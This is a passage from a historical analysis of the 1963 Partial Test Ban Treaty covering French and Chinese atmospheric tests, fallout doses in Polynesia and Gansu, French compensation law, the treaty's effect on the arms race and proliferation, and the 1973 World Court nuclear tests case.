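| Yield from fission (megatons) | 6.1 | 12.2 | 18.3 |
| As a share of world fission yield, 189 megatons | 3.2% | 6.5% | 9.7% |
| Compared with fission yield in 1961–62, 90 megatons | 6.8% | 13.6% | 20.3% |

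Fission yield is a better measure of fallout than total yield, because strontium-90, caesium-137 and iodine-131 all come from fission. The French and Chinese tests amounted to 12% of the total yield of the 1961–62 tests but about 20% of their fission yield, because the largest Soviet bombs drew most of their energy from fusion. The 50-megaton explosion of 1961 was 97% fusion, by design. The committee had to assume a fission share of about a third for most of the other very large Soviet tests, so the figure of 90 megatons for the fission yield of 1961–62 is an estimate.

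Burkart gives the older world total of 545 megatons, which the committee cut to 440 after governments released more data. Using the older total would reduce the holdouts' share to under 6%.

Testing in 1961 and 1962 was exceptionally heavy, so any programme looks small beside it. But French and Chinese tests left most of the cut in place even when compared with the more ordinary years from 1952 to 1958. The original parties exploded about 22 megatons a year in the atmosphere in that period, while France and China averaged 1.8 megatons a year from 1964 to 1980, about a twelfth as much.

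The treaty's share of the cut is harder to judge, because the United States and the Soviet Union carried out their last atmospheric tests in November and December 1962, months before they signed it. Their earlier moratorium had lasted less than three years, and the treaty contributed by making this second halt last.

### The yearly dose

Scientists measure radiation dose in sieverts, a unit weighted for biological harm. The legal limit for public exposure from nuclear activities in France is one thousandth of a sievert (a millisievert) a year, or 1,000 microsieverts. The average person's dose from fallout peaked at 113 microsieverts in 1963, as debris from the tests of the previous two years came down. The committee's estimates for later years, rounded, are as follows:

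| Year | World average (microsieverts) | Southern hemisphere (microsieverts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 113 | 17 |
| 1965 | 45 | 12 |
| 1968 | 22 | 9 |
| 1971 | 21 | 10 |
| 1974 | 16 | 8 |
| 1980 | 11 | 3 |
| 1999 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

The world average fell by 80% in five years. It then hardly moved until 1971, in large part because of the French and Chinese hydrogen bomb tests. From 1968 onwards, most of the new strontium-90 in the northern hemisphere came from Chinese tests. In the southern hemisphere, most of it came from French tests until 1976 and from Chinese tests after that. The amount of strontium-90 on the ground worldwide stayed almost level from 1967 to 1972 because new debris replaced what decayed.

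Individual test seasons show up in the yearly figures. The southern average rose from 8.5 microsieverts in 1969 to 11 in 1970, when France resumed testing after a year's break, and rose again, from 6.1 to 8, in 1974. The world average rose from 13.2 in 1976 to 14.6 in 1977, after China's largest test. These increases are small compared with the drop from 113 microsieverts.

Some of the dose in these years also came from tests before the treaty. In 1971 nearly half of it came from caesium in the soil and radiocarbon, most of which dated from before the treaty. French and Chinese tests produced about 11% of the fission debris that spread around the world, and the average person had received about one millisievert from all fallout by 1999. If the dose was in proportion to the debris, the two countries' tests gave the average person roughly 0.11 millisieverts over several decades, as much as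 all fallout had given in 1963 alone. This probably overstates the French part, because only about a tenth of the world's population lives in the southern hemisphere.

### Radiocarbon

Carbon-14, or radiocarbon, has a half-life of 5,730 years, compared with about 30 years for strontium-90 and caesium-137, which are also in fallout. It forms when neutrons from an explosion turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which becomes part of the carbon dioxide that plants take up and so enters food.

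The yearly dose from radiocarbon was never large. It peaked at 7.7 microsieverts in 1964 and fell every year from 1965 to 1980, while France and China were testing. By the end of the century it was about a quarter of its peak, as the carbon had spread through the oceans and living things. The committee attributes the radiocarbon mainly to fusion, and France and China account for about 5% of the world's fusion yield, so their share of the radiocarbon is smaller than their share of the strontium.

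Over the very long run, however, most of the dose comes from radiocarbon. The committee estimates that atmospheric testing will eventually give the average person 3.5 millisieverts, including 2.5 from radiocarbon. Most of the radiocarbon dose will reach people not yet born, over thousands of years. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, suggests that it might be better to stop adding up such doses once the yearly amount becomes insignificant. This is reasonable for judging the danger to any one person, but the cutoff matters less for comparing countries, because the holdouts' share is small with or without it.

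### Why yield is a poor guide to local harm

The Soviet tests at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, yielded about 240 megatons, more than half the world total, and nearly all took place high in the air. The American tests in Nevada yielded only about one megaton in all, but many of the devices exploded on towers or on the ground. The committee estimated that the Nevada tests left almost eight times as much fission debris within a few thousand kilometres of the site as the Novaya Zemlya tests did.

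Kennedy had feared that newcomers to testing would pollute more, but their tests produced proportionally less local and regional fallout than American ones. About 35% of the fission debris from American atmospheric tests came down locally or regionally, mostly in the Pacific, compared with about 3% for the French tests in Polynesia and 1% for the Chinese ones. The French figure may be too low. The committee assigns no local fallout to the 2.6-megaton test, but under its own rule an explosion of that size counts as a true air burst only above about 1,280 metres, and French balloons usually hung at less than half that height.

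The age of the debris also matters. Iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days, collects in the thyroid gland. People take it in mostly through fresh milk. A multi-megaton explosion carries its debris into the stratosphere, where it stays for months, so almost all the iodine decays before the debris comes down. A smaller explosion leaves its debris in the lower air, and rain can bring it to the ground within days.

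Two Chinese tests in the autumn of 1976 show the difference between fallout from the lower atmosphere and fallout from the stratosphere. The first, on 26 September, yielded about 100 kilotons and left most of its debris in the lower atmosphere. It caused the more urgent concern, because rain in early October brought some of the debris down on the eastern United States, where monitors found iodine-131 in milk. The second, on 17 November, yielded 4 megatons and sent its debris into the stratosphere, adding more to the long-lived fallout. At the American monitoring stations in New York and Miami, the average amount of strontium-90 in the air roughly tripled in 1977, but it was still less than a fiftieth of the level American stations had recorded in 1963.

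### Tahiti, July 1974

The French test that most affected the population of Polynesia was small. On 17 July 1974 France exploded a four-kiloton device, code-named Centaure, from a balloon 270 metres above Mururoa. By the committee's rule this was easily high enough to avoid local fallout. French safety officials expected some debris to drift north over the atolls of Hao and Tureia, but not enough to justify calling off the test. The cloud rose to 5,200 metres instead of the 8,500 they had predicted, and the wind turned towards the west. Two days later the cloud reached Tahiti, about 1,200 kilometres away, where heavy rain washed the debris down.

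The Centaure test provided 0.04% of the yield of the Polynesian tests. But French scientists estimated, in figures the committee published in 2000, that it caused 67 of the 70 man-sieverts (the sum of everyone's doses) that Polynesians received from the five tests that exposed them most. Tahiti had about 84,000 inhabitants at risk. The other islands in the estimate had only a few hundred, but individual doses there were higher. The first test of the programme gave people in the Gambier Islands an estimated 5.5 millisieverts.

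France's Atomic Energy Commission, which designed the weapons, made more detailed estimates in 2006. It put the dose from Centaure in the area around Papeete, the capital, at about 0.5 millisieverts for an adult and 1.2 for a small child. It estimated that a small child in the Gambier Islands received 3 to 10 millisieverts from the first test. All these doses are far below the worst from American testing. The Bravo explosion of 1954 gave the people of Rongelap, in the Marshall Islands, an average of 1,900 millisieverts before the Americans evacuated them.

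Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed (2022), in *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*, checked the official estimates against more than 200 declassified documents from the French military's radiation services. They kept the Atomic Energy Commission's method but replaced the figures they found to be wrong. They also fed historical weather data into a computer model of the atmosphere to trace the cloud from the Centaure test over islands where nobody had measured the fallout.

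For Papeete they found three main problems:

1. The official study used the fallout that a station at Mahina, on Tahiti, recorded on 19 July alone. Including the other days raises the amount by 36%.
2. It assumed that the Papeete area received 13% as much fallout as Mahina. The original 1974 map shows up to 30%, and readings taken away from the roads were typically higher, which could raise the figure to about 39%.
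3. There were no measurements for vegetables at the Papeete market that month. The official study substituted those from Paea, the least contaminated market on the island. Using figures from Hitiaa, the most contaminated, nearly triples the dose from vegetables.

With these changes and an allowance for measurement error, the highest plausible dose in Papeete rises from 0.45 to 1.24 millisieverts for an adult, and from 1.2 to 2.3 for a child of one or two. Philippe and his co-authors also noticed that the official study treated the most contaminated part of Tahiti as uninhabited, although the census showed people living there. For the tests that affected the Gambier Islands and Tureia, they concluded that most of the official maximums were too low by a factor of 1.5 to 4. For one test with few measurements, the factor may be about ten.

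By one estimate, about 110,000 people in French Polynesia, 90% of its population in 1974, could have received a radiation dose of more than one millisievert in a year. That is about ten times as many as the official estimates imply. French law allowed the state to refuse compensation to anyone whose dose had stayed below that threshold.

The new figures are upper limits, so as many as 110,000 people may have received a dose above the threshold of one millisievert, but the actual number could be lower. For adults in Papeete, the result also depends on the dose assumed from vegetables. With the official figure for food and the new figures for everything else, the adult maximum is 0.98 millisieverts, just under the threshold. The maximum for children exceeds the threshold with either food figure. An upper limit was still the right thing to calculate, because the law gave claimants the benefit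 of the doubt and the official study gave no range for Papeete. Declassified records also show that French officials in the 1970s themselves assigned Papeete a dose above one millisievert for 1974.

Outside checks on the official figures had been weak. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed them in 2009 and 2010, but assumed that all the data and calculations were correct. The state's compensation committee, CIVEN, acknowledged that it had never verified them. Better measurements may not exist for many places. According to Schoenberger's *radiological risk imposition as environmental violence*, France ran just over 30 monitoring stations in a territory of 118 islands and atolls spread over an area the size of continental Europe. The French Foreign Ministry had promised in 1963 that the Pacific tests would be safe for the people living there. Even by the official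 estimates, some children in the Gambier Islands received several times today's yearly radiation limit from a single test.

### Downwind of Lop Nur

Much less is known about people near the Chinese site. The committee had only limited information on local fallout from the 22 tests. Its figures come from towns in Gansu, the next province to the east, 400 to 800 kilometres from the explosions. Chinese researchers estimated that people there received 0.02 to 0.11 millisieverts from radiation outside the body, over 90% of it from three tests.

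A later study, based on soil samples from 1987 to 1992, gave much higher figures. It estimated that caesium-137 in north-western Gansu would give people between 1.5 and 10 millisieverts over the long term. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one covers exposure around the time of the tests and the later one adds up doses over decades. Some of the caesium may also have come from Soviet tests in neighbouring Kazakhstan. Even so, the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on the lower estimate as a measure of total harm.

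Neither study covers Xinjiang, and the committee gives no dose for its capital, Ürümqi, or the town of Korla. Both are closer to Lop Nur than any of the Gansu towns, but the prevailing winds blew towards Gansu, so their residents did not necessarily receive higher doses. Five of China's six surface tests used devices of about 20 kilotons, similar in size to the French barge test that contaminated the Gambier Islands. Serious local exposure in Xinjiang is therefore possible, but outsiders cannot establish how many people it affected, or how badly, without access to Chinese measurements and health records.

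### Compensation in France

France denied for decades that its tests had made people ill. In 2009 Hervé Morin, the defence minister, announced a compensation scheme and said that about 150,000 people, including military personnel, workers and residents, had "theoretically" been exposed. Scientific American's *France to pay nuclear testing victims* quotes his promise that "the burden of proof will be reversed", meaning the state would have to show that the tests had not caused an illness.

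The law parliament passed in 2010 covered people who had been in the affected parts of Algeria or Polynesia and later developed one of a list of cancers. It required the state to presume that the tests had caused the cancer unless the risk was "negligible", but this exception was applied so broadly that the presumption rarely held. Philippe and colleagues report that by 2017 the state had received 1,039 claims and paid 31.

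Parliament removed the exception in 2017, and for a time almost everyone who met the basic conditions could win compensation. At the end of 2018 it introduced the threshold of one millisievert a year. In 2020 it tried to apply the threshold to older claims, but the Constitutional Council struck that down in December 2021. Success rates had improved by then. CIVEN processed 199 claims in 2021, accepted 46% of them and paid out US$16.6 million, according to RNZ Pacific's *France pays out US$16m on nearly 100 Tahiti nuclear compensation claims* (2022).

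A parliamentary inquiry in 2025 concluded that the compensation scheme for nuclear test victims had to change and that France should ask for forgiveness. Its chairman, Didier Le Gac, and its rapporteur, the Polynesian deputy Mereana Reid Arbelot, took up a bill based on its work. Both chambers approved the bill unanimously on first reading in 2026. LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026) reports that the government tried and failed to rewrite it at the last stage. The National Assembly gave final approval on 1 December 2026.

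The new law abolishes the exposure threshold and reopens claims the state had rejected, but tightens some residence conditions in Polynesia, according to Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* (2026). Compensation will therefore no longer depend on the dispute over whether an adult in Papeete received 0.5 or 1.2 millisieverts.

Few people had benefited before the change. *France Pass Landmark Legislation* (2026), by the nuclear test veterans' organisation LABRATS, puts the number recognised and compensated since 2010 at 1,545. Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, objected to the estimated cost of 2.3 billion euros. *Essais nucléaires en Polynésie* (Nacer, 2026) gives this as the cost over 10 years, while Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) gives it as the cost over 10 to 20 years.

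CIVEN paid an average of roughly US$180,000 for each accepted claim in 2021, and at that rate the estimated 2.3 billion euros would cover well over 10,000 new claims. This is plausible, since Philippe and his co-authors estimate that about 10,000 of the 110,000 Polynesians in their study developed a cancer on the official list between 1975 and 2020. On standard assumptions about risk, the estimated radiation doses would explain only about one in a hundred of those cancers. But no medical test can identify which ones, so the state can compensate the people its nuclear tests harmed only by also paying many whose cancers had other causes.

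## Whether the treaty slowed the arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons

The 1963 treaty did little to slow the American and Soviet arms race, and its effect on the spread of nuclear weapons was probably small. It was meant to do more than reduce fallout. The preamble, reproduced by the US National Archives, names the parties' principal aim as general disarmament, which would "put an end to the armaments race", and commits them to keep negotiating until all tests ended. Kennedy also hoped the treaty would help keep other countries from getting the bomb. The arms race continued largely unslowed mainly because the treaty allowed underground tests, and France and China had little to do with it.

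### More tests, underground

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out 568 nuclear tests up to the end of 1963 and 1,177 after that, according to the yearly figures in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. All the later tests were underground.

| Underground tests | To the end of 1963 | From 1964 |
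|---|---|---|
| United States | 132 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 2 | 494 |
| Britain | 2 | 22 |
| France | 5 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 22 |

The United States was already moving its tests underground before the treaty, and 57 of its 96 tests in 1962 were underground. From 1964 to 1970 it averaged 45 tests a year, nearly double its pace between 1951 and 1958. The Soviet Union had more to learn about underground testing. It carried out only nine underground tests in 1964 and did not reach 20 in a year until 1971. Its crews also had trouble containing the debris. Between 1966 and 1990, a Swedish defence laboratory detected leaks from six Soviet and two American underground tests. *Nuclear Explosions 1945-1998* (Bergkvist and Ferm, 2000) counts these leaks as violations of the treaty.

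The slow Soviet start is some evidence that the treaty held back weapons development for a few years. The two powers also never returned to the pace of 1961 and 1962, when together they averaged 122 tests a year. But that burst of testing followed a moratorium of nearly three years, and they might not have kept up the pace even without the treaty.

The number of tests is only a rough guide to what the designers achieved. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010), a commentary on declassified American papers, reports that the Pentagon opposed a complete ban in the mid-1960s because it would have hindered work on MIRVs, sets of warheads that a single missile carries and aims at separate targets. The 1963 treaty did not prevent that work or the development of a warhead for the Spartan anti-missile missile. The United States tested the Spartan warhead in a large underground explosion in Alaska in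 1971.

American officials had foreseen this. John McCone, the director of the CIA, wrote in July 1963 that an enforced ban on all tests would "freeze the present status of nuclear weapons" apart from modest refinements (McCone (1963), in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense*). Nobody expected a partial ban to do the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had pointed out in February that designers could study most of the important principles in tests below three kilotons. They were warning that the Soviet Union could cheat on a complete ban, but their point also implied that a treaty allowing underground tests would leave most weapons research untouched.

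The treaty closed off the development of enormous bombs, because they could not be tested underground, where the treaty still allowed tests. After the Soviet 50-megaton explosion in 1961, Edward Teller and other advisers to the US Air Force suggested considering weapons of up to 1,000 megatons. But the idea seems to have faded independently of the treaty, and both powers were already more interested in lighter warheads.

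The United States and the Soviet Union would probably not have tested much less if France and China had signed, since each was mainly trying to keep up with the other. The Joint Chiefs had also made continued testing a condition of their support for the treaty, and Kennedy had promised the Senate a vigorous underground programme. China did add to the American effort, however. In 1967 Washington at first justified a Spartan-type anti-missile system as a defence against Chinese missiles. It also kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric testing, partly in case China tested extensively. The National Security Archive estimates that this readiness had cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by 1993, when Congress ended it.

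### Who got the bomb afterwards

Kennedy's fear of 15 or more nuclear powers in the 1970s did not come true. By 1975 six countries had exploded a nuclear device, and Israel had probably built weapons without announcing a test.

The treaty deserves only limited credit for the difference, because other American forecasts from before the treaty were much closer to what happened. In July 1962 McNamara told Kennedy that up to 16 countries would have the resources to build nuclear weapons within ten years, but that only a few would. He thought China, Israel, India and Sweden were likely to build them, and possibly South Africa. All but Sweden eventually did. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), finished five weeks before the signing, counted eight capable countries besides France and the original parties. It found that only China had started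 a weapons programme, expected Israel to try, and predicted no widespread proliferation over the next ten years. That forecast was not conditional on a test ban.

Six countries acquired nuclear weapons after August 1963, and four of them had signed or joined the treaty:

| Country | Position under the 1963 treaty | First announced test |
|---|---|---|
| China | Not a party | October 1964, in the atmosphere |
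| Israel | Party since 1964 | None |
| India | Party since 1963 | May 1974, underground |
| South Africa | Party since 1963 | None; later dismantled its weapons |
| Pakistan | Signed in 1963, ratified in 1988 | May 1998, underground |
| North Korea | Not a party | October 2006, underground |

The treaty may have influenced how these countries tested. After China, every newcomer that announced a test held it underground, including North Korea, which had no obligation to. A possible exception came in 1979, when an American Vela satellite recorded what looked like a nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* cites strong evidence that it was an atmospheric test, probably by Israel with South African help. No government has officially confirmed this. If this is true, Israel and South Africa violated the treaty, since both were parties to it.

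The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, credits the treaty with slowing the spread of weapons by making tests much more expensive. The CIA estimate partly supports him. The agency expected underground testing to add costs, cause considerable delays and yield less information. But it also estimated that a minimal programme would cost $140 million to $180 million up to its first explosion, with research facilities and plutonium accounting for more than three-quarters of that. A government willing to pay for a reactor and a plutonium plant was unlikely to give up because it had to test underground. The extra difficulty mattered more to a country that wanted hydrogen bombs and needed many tests.

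### India's test

India signed the 1963 treaty three days after the original parties and ratified it that October. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device underground and described the explosion as peaceful. The treaty applied equally to peaceful explosions and weapons tests, but an underground explosion complied with it provided that no radioactive debris crossed India's border.

The word "peaceful" also helped India because the United States and the Soviet Union had made it respectable. NTI, an American research organisation, counts 27 American and 116 Soviet explosions for supposedly civil purposes, such as digging canals or making underground stores for gas. Bergkvist and Ferm point out that civil and military devices have no major differences, and that a civil explosion can provide valuable experience for weapons work.

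India first exploded a nuclear device in 1974. In 1963, the CIA's analysts thought it could free its main plutonium-producing reactor from foreign controls in about two years and explode a device two or three years later, around 1968. A supporter of the treaty could credit it with some of the six-year delay, but the analysts listed other reasons for India to hesitate, including the cost and Nehru's opposition.

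China influenced India's decision much more than the treaty did. The border war of 1962 had convinced most Indians that China was a danger, and the analysts expected a Chinese bomb to strengthen those who wanted an Indian one. They doubted that a Chinese bomb would be enough to make India start a weapons programme at once, but expected India to prepare so that it could start one quickly. Pakistan in turn tested in 1998, about two weeks after India tested again.

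China, which stayed out of the treaty, thus contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. But India was reacting to China's bomb, not its refusal to sign, so China's joining the treaty would have removed India's motive only if China had also given up the bomb.

### The countries that held back

West Germany was already unlikely to build nuclear weapons before the treaty, although people who think the treaty restrained other countries often cite it as an example. In 1954 it had promised its Western allies not to make atomic weapons on its territory. Its public was opposed, it had nowhere to test, and the CIA found no sign that it was planning a bomb. It signed the treaty on 19 August 1963, despite the irritation of Konrad Adenauer, who complained to McNamara that Washington had not consulted him.

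The treaty added to West Germany's 1954 promise, which covered only production on German soil. American analysts thought France might bring Germany into its nuclear programme in exchange for money or technical help. By signing, Bonn promised not to take part in atmospheric tests anywhere, which ruled out joining the French tests in the Pacific. The treaty therefore made it slightly harder for France, which had not signed, to work with West Germany, though it did not prevent the two from cooperating on reactors, missiles or underground tests.

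Sweden is a better example. It could have carried out a first test two or three years after deciding to build a bomb, but its government kept postponing the decision. CIA analysts expected the pressure for a Swedish bomb to grow if more countries acquired nuclear weapons and there was no progress towards a test ban or wider disarmament. Sweden signed the treaty in August 1963 and never built a bomb. The treaty may have helped, but Sweden had already been hesitating for years before it signed.

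The treaty bound some countries that were close to having a nuclear weapons programme, so the charge that it bound only countries without one is a little too harsh. But it did not stop Israel and India, which were also close.

Some American officials doubted that any test ban could slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In November 1964, a month after China's first test, Rostow (1964), the State Department's chief planner, argued in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* that each government made its own "complex politico-military calculus". He thought Washington would have to work on the particular factors in each capital and could not rely on general measures such as a ban on all tests. In 1978 the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs went further, denying any "causative relationship" between a test ban and the spread of weapons. He was not a neutral judge, since the Chiefs wanted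 to continue testing.

The US arms control agency said in 1965 that a complete ban would not be an "iron-clad assurance" but would strengthen inhibitions worldwide. Its officials later added that a country had to test a weapon to win the full prestige of owning one. These are reasonable arguments for a complete ban, but McNamara thought a ban on atmospheric tests alone would have a "more limited" effect and would do nothing to make testing itself illegitimate.

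The treaty may have done more good by making other agreements easier. In February 1963 the arms control agency predicted that a test ban would not be a significant obstacle to new nuclear powers but would greatly improve the chances of other measures. In early 1965 a panel advising President Johnson, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, still regarded the 1963 treaty as something to build on. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Nobody can tell whether governments would have negotiated it without the test ban, because the two powers had other strong reasons to want it, above all the Soviet fear of a West German bomb.

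### Thirty-three years to a complete ban

Britain and the United States had proposed an atmospheric ban as early as April 1959, as a first step towards a complete one, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A treaty banning all tests did not follow until 1996. Critics of the 1963 treaty think it caused much of that delay.

They have two good arguments. The treaty eased the fear of fallout, which had given public campaigns against testing much of their strength, and American presidents then lost interest in a complete ban. According to Burr, Lyndon Johnson cared about one mainly for its public relations value. In 1966 the arms control agency proposed limiting the size of underground tests, but the Atomic Energy Commission opposed the limit and Dean Rusk thought it had only "popgun" importance. Richard Nixon's government studied a complete ban, then cancelled the meeting to discuss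 the study. When Soviet officials raised a complete ban again in 1974, Nixon settled for a hastily negotiated treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, because he wanted something to sign at a summit.

The critics can also point to the promises Kennedy made to win the Senate's consent. Those promises kept the weapons laboratories busy and well funded, and the laboratories became some of the most effective opponents of a complete ban in the 1970s.

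Defenders reply that no complete ban was available in 1963. The two sides were closer on inspections than their public positions suggested, since Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five a year and Khrushchev had offered two or three. The Americans had also asked for more inspections than they needed, partly because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. But in March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add "a single one", and in July he withdrew even the two or three. A complete ban would also have had to pass the Senate over the opposition of the Joint Chiefs. In 1999, when tests were far easier to detect, the Senate rejected the CTBT by 51 votes to 48.

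The defenders are right about 1963, but the later years are harder to judge. Continued fallout might have kept the public angry enough to force Johnson or Nixon to accept a complete ban. It might also have gone on harming people's health for years without leading to one. The difficulties over inspections and the opposition of the laboratories would have remained in either case, so the partial ban was probably not the main cause of the delay in reaching a complete ban.

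The treaty's amendment clause offered a route to a complete ban. In 1988 a group of states proposed extending the ban to underground tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*. The United States strongly opposed the change and, as an original party, could veto it.

### Paris and Beijing in the later talks

The most serious attempt at a complete test ban before the 1990s took place between 1977 and 1980, when Jimmy Carter's government negotiated with the Soviet Union and Britain. France and China again took no part. The Soviet Union had been worried about the two staying out, and in 1975 it had proposed a complete ban that would take effect only when all the nuclear powers joined, but by 1977 it was willing to begin with three.

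The two sides also disagreed about peaceful nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union wanted to allow them, and the United States objected that this would encourage other countries to copy India. In November 1977 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, accepted a temporary halt to them. Carter had wanted a permanent treaty, but under pressure from the weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs he cut its proposed length to five years and then to three. His advisers also feared that a fight over testing would endanger SALT II, a treaty limiting missiles and bombers, in the Senate. According to the American negotiator Herbert York, "all was lost" after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

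French and Chinese testing did complicate American policy in one way. In January 1979 Carter met Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, in Washington. He wanted China to stop testing in the atmosphere, so he suggested that Chinese officials talk to his science adviser about how to make underground testing easier. He offered this help while negotiating a treaty to ban all underground tests.

The State Department learned of the offer weeks later and was dismayed. Its officials thought the offer would feed Soviet suspicions, alarm India and encourage people in Taiwan and South Korea who wanted a bomb. They recommended that if the United States had to help, it should offer something harmless, such as unclassified advice on seismology. Carter limited the offer to unclassified technology, but China did not take it up at the time. When the United States protested against China's atmospheric test of October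 1980, which proved to be its last, China replied that it could move its testing underground faster with American technology. State Department officials again saw serious drawbacks to helping, including the charge that the nuclear powers helped one another while denying weapons to everyone else. They suggested that the United States might do nothing until it had reviewed its security relations with China.

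## Whether the World Court case and Pacific protest ended French atmospheric tests

Australia and New Zealand had joined the 1963 treaty, but they could not use it against France because France was not a party. In May 1973 they instead sued France in the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court often called the World Court. France refused to appear, ignored an order to avoid causing fallout on the two countries, and carried out two more series of atmospheric tests. The last test was in September 1974, three months before the Court ruled, so the ruling cannot have ended the tests. The lawsuit and the protests around it probably helped to end them, but only because France was by then almost ready to test underground in the Pacific.

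### Protest at sea and on the docks

Opposition began in French Polynesia. According to Obsarm, a French disarmament group, the Polynesian politician John Teariki spoke against the tests in the territorial assembly and the French parliament as soon as the plan to move them from Algeria became known. He had already signed a protest against the American tests at Christmas Island in 1962. But the government in Paris controlled defence, so Polynesian politicians could not block the tests.

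For several years Australia and New Zealand did little more than send diplomatic protests. In late 1972 both countries elected Labour governments, led by Gough Whitlam and Norman Kirk, which pressed France much harder. On 3 January 1973 Whitlam's government asked France to stop testing in the atmosphere and formally promise not to start again. France replied on 7 February that its tests did not violate any rule of international law.

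Some protesters sailed to the test site. In 1972 David McTaggart, a Canadian, took a small yacht to Mururoa for Greenpeace, then a new environmental group, and a French naval vessel rammed it. He went back in August 1973, and French sailors boarded the yacht and beat him. Another boat, the *Fri*, carried protesters from several countries, including for a time a retired French general, Jacques Pâris de Bollardière. France had declared the sea around the atoll dangerous to shipping during tests, but much of it was international water. When protest boats were there, the French navy therefore had to choose between delaying a test, exploding a bomb near foreign civilians and seizing foreign vessels on the high seas.

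In June 1973 Kirk sent the frigate *Otago* to Mururoa with a cabinet minister on board, and a second frigate, the *Canterbury*, later took its place. Each crew watched a test from outside French territorial waters. Kirk wanted the crews there as witnesses whose reports would draw the world's attention, and they had no orders to interfere.

Trade unions in Australia and New Zealand refused to handle French ships, aircraft and mail. Peru broke off diplomatic relations with France in 1973, and Argentina, Peru and Fiji asked the World Court for copies of the case papers. The synod of the French Reformed Church also protested. In ERF's *Les essais nucléaires français* (1973), it said it was scandalised that the government held these supposedly harmless experiments thousands of kilometres away. The boycotts were a nuisance for France but not a serious economic threat, because only a small share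 of its exports went to Australia and New Zealand.

### The claims and the argument over jurisdiction

Australia and New Zealand each filed a case on 9 May 1973. The order that the judges issued the following month, in the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), lists Australia's three claims:

1. Australia and its people, like all others, had a right to be free from atmospheric nuclear tests by any country.
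2. Fallout that landed on Australia without its consent violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation.
3. By interfering with ships and aircraft and polluting the sea, France infringed the freedom of the high seas.

The second claim was the strongest, because Australia did not have to show that anyone had fallen ill or that a general ban on testing bound France. Britain's atomic bomb tests in Australia in the 1950s were awkward for Australia, but they did not undermine this claim because the Australian government had consented to them.

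France answered the health argument by citing reports from Australia's own National Radiation Advisory Committee, which had concluded every year from 1967 to 1972 that French fallout did not endanger Australians. The doses were indeed small. In 1971 they were about a hundredth of the yearly limit France sets today. France added that if Australia was complaining of pollution above a legal threshold, it was hard to see which rule set it.

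The Court first needed jurisdiction. It can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its authority, and Australia argued on two grounds that France had.

The first was the General Act of 1928, a League of Nations-era treaty under which governments agreed to submit their legal disputes to an international court. Australia and France had both joined it on 21 May 1931. France argued that the Act had been part of the League system and had fallen out of use when the League ended. Australia replied that the Act was still in force, and cited French statements that seemed to assume this.

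The second was France's declaration of 20 May 1966, which accepted the Court's jurisdiction in general but made an exception for "disputes concerning activities connected with national defence". France wrote this exception six weeks before its first test in Polynesia, presumably with such a lawsuit in mind. Australia questioned whether developing nuclear weapons counted as national defence. It also argued that if the exception let France decide for itself what counted, the exception was invalid and France's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction stood without it. Both arguments were weak, because a bomb programme is plainly connected with defence, and if the exception was invalid, the acceptance that depended on it might be invalid too.

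The case therefore rested mainly on the General Act. France said its more recent declaration should prevail over that older treaty, but Australia answered that a state cannot change its treaty duties by its own declaration.

France argued in a letter of 16 May and its annex that the Court was "manifestly not competent", and asked it to strike out the case. France sent no lawyers to the hearings.

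### The order of June 1973

Australia and New Zealand asked for provisional measures, orders that protect the parties' rights until a court has decided the case. The judges could grant these before settling whether the court had jurisdiction, as long as the treaties Australia relied on seemed, at first sight, to offer a possible basis for it. They also had to consider whether Australia might suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair.

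The judges set a low standard for harm. The scientific reports before them, including those of the UN committee on radiation, did "not exclude the possibility" that fallout might be shown to cause irreparable damage in Australia. On 22 June 1973, by eight votes to six, they ruled that France should avoid any nuclear test that dropped fallout on Australia until they decided the case. They made a similar order for New Zealand. They declined to protect the other rights that Australia claimed, such as the freedom of the high seas, so the order did not forbid atmospheric tests as such. But France could hardly test in the air over Mururoa without sending some debris to Australia.

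The French judge, André Gros, voted against the order, while Sir Garfield Barwick, Australia's chief justice and its appointee in the case, voted for it. Isaac Forster, a Senegalese judge, objected that the Court should have examined its jurisdiction more closely before issuing any order, because France's exception for national defence was so clear.

France tested in July and August 1973 and again from June to September 1974. On 28 August 1973 it tested a complete tactical bomb, dropped from a Mirage fighter. Australia reported fresh fallout to the Court and called the tests "a clear and deliberate breach" of the order. Lawyers at the time disagreed about whether provisional measures were legally binding, and the Court did not rule that they were until 2001, in a case between Germany and the United States. France maintained that the Court had no authority over the matter at all, rather than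 relying on that doubt. On 2 January 1974 it gave notice that it was leaving the General Act, which closed the legal route that Australia and New Zealand had used.

### What French leaders said in 1974

President Georges Pompidou, de Gaulle's successor, died in April 1974, and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing won the election to replace him on 19 May. *Pacific tests to go on* (1974), an article in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, reported that Giscard would definitely authorise further tests. He did, but on 8 June, less than two weeks after he took office, his staff announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. The next day he dismissed a minister, Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber, for publicly opposing the series.

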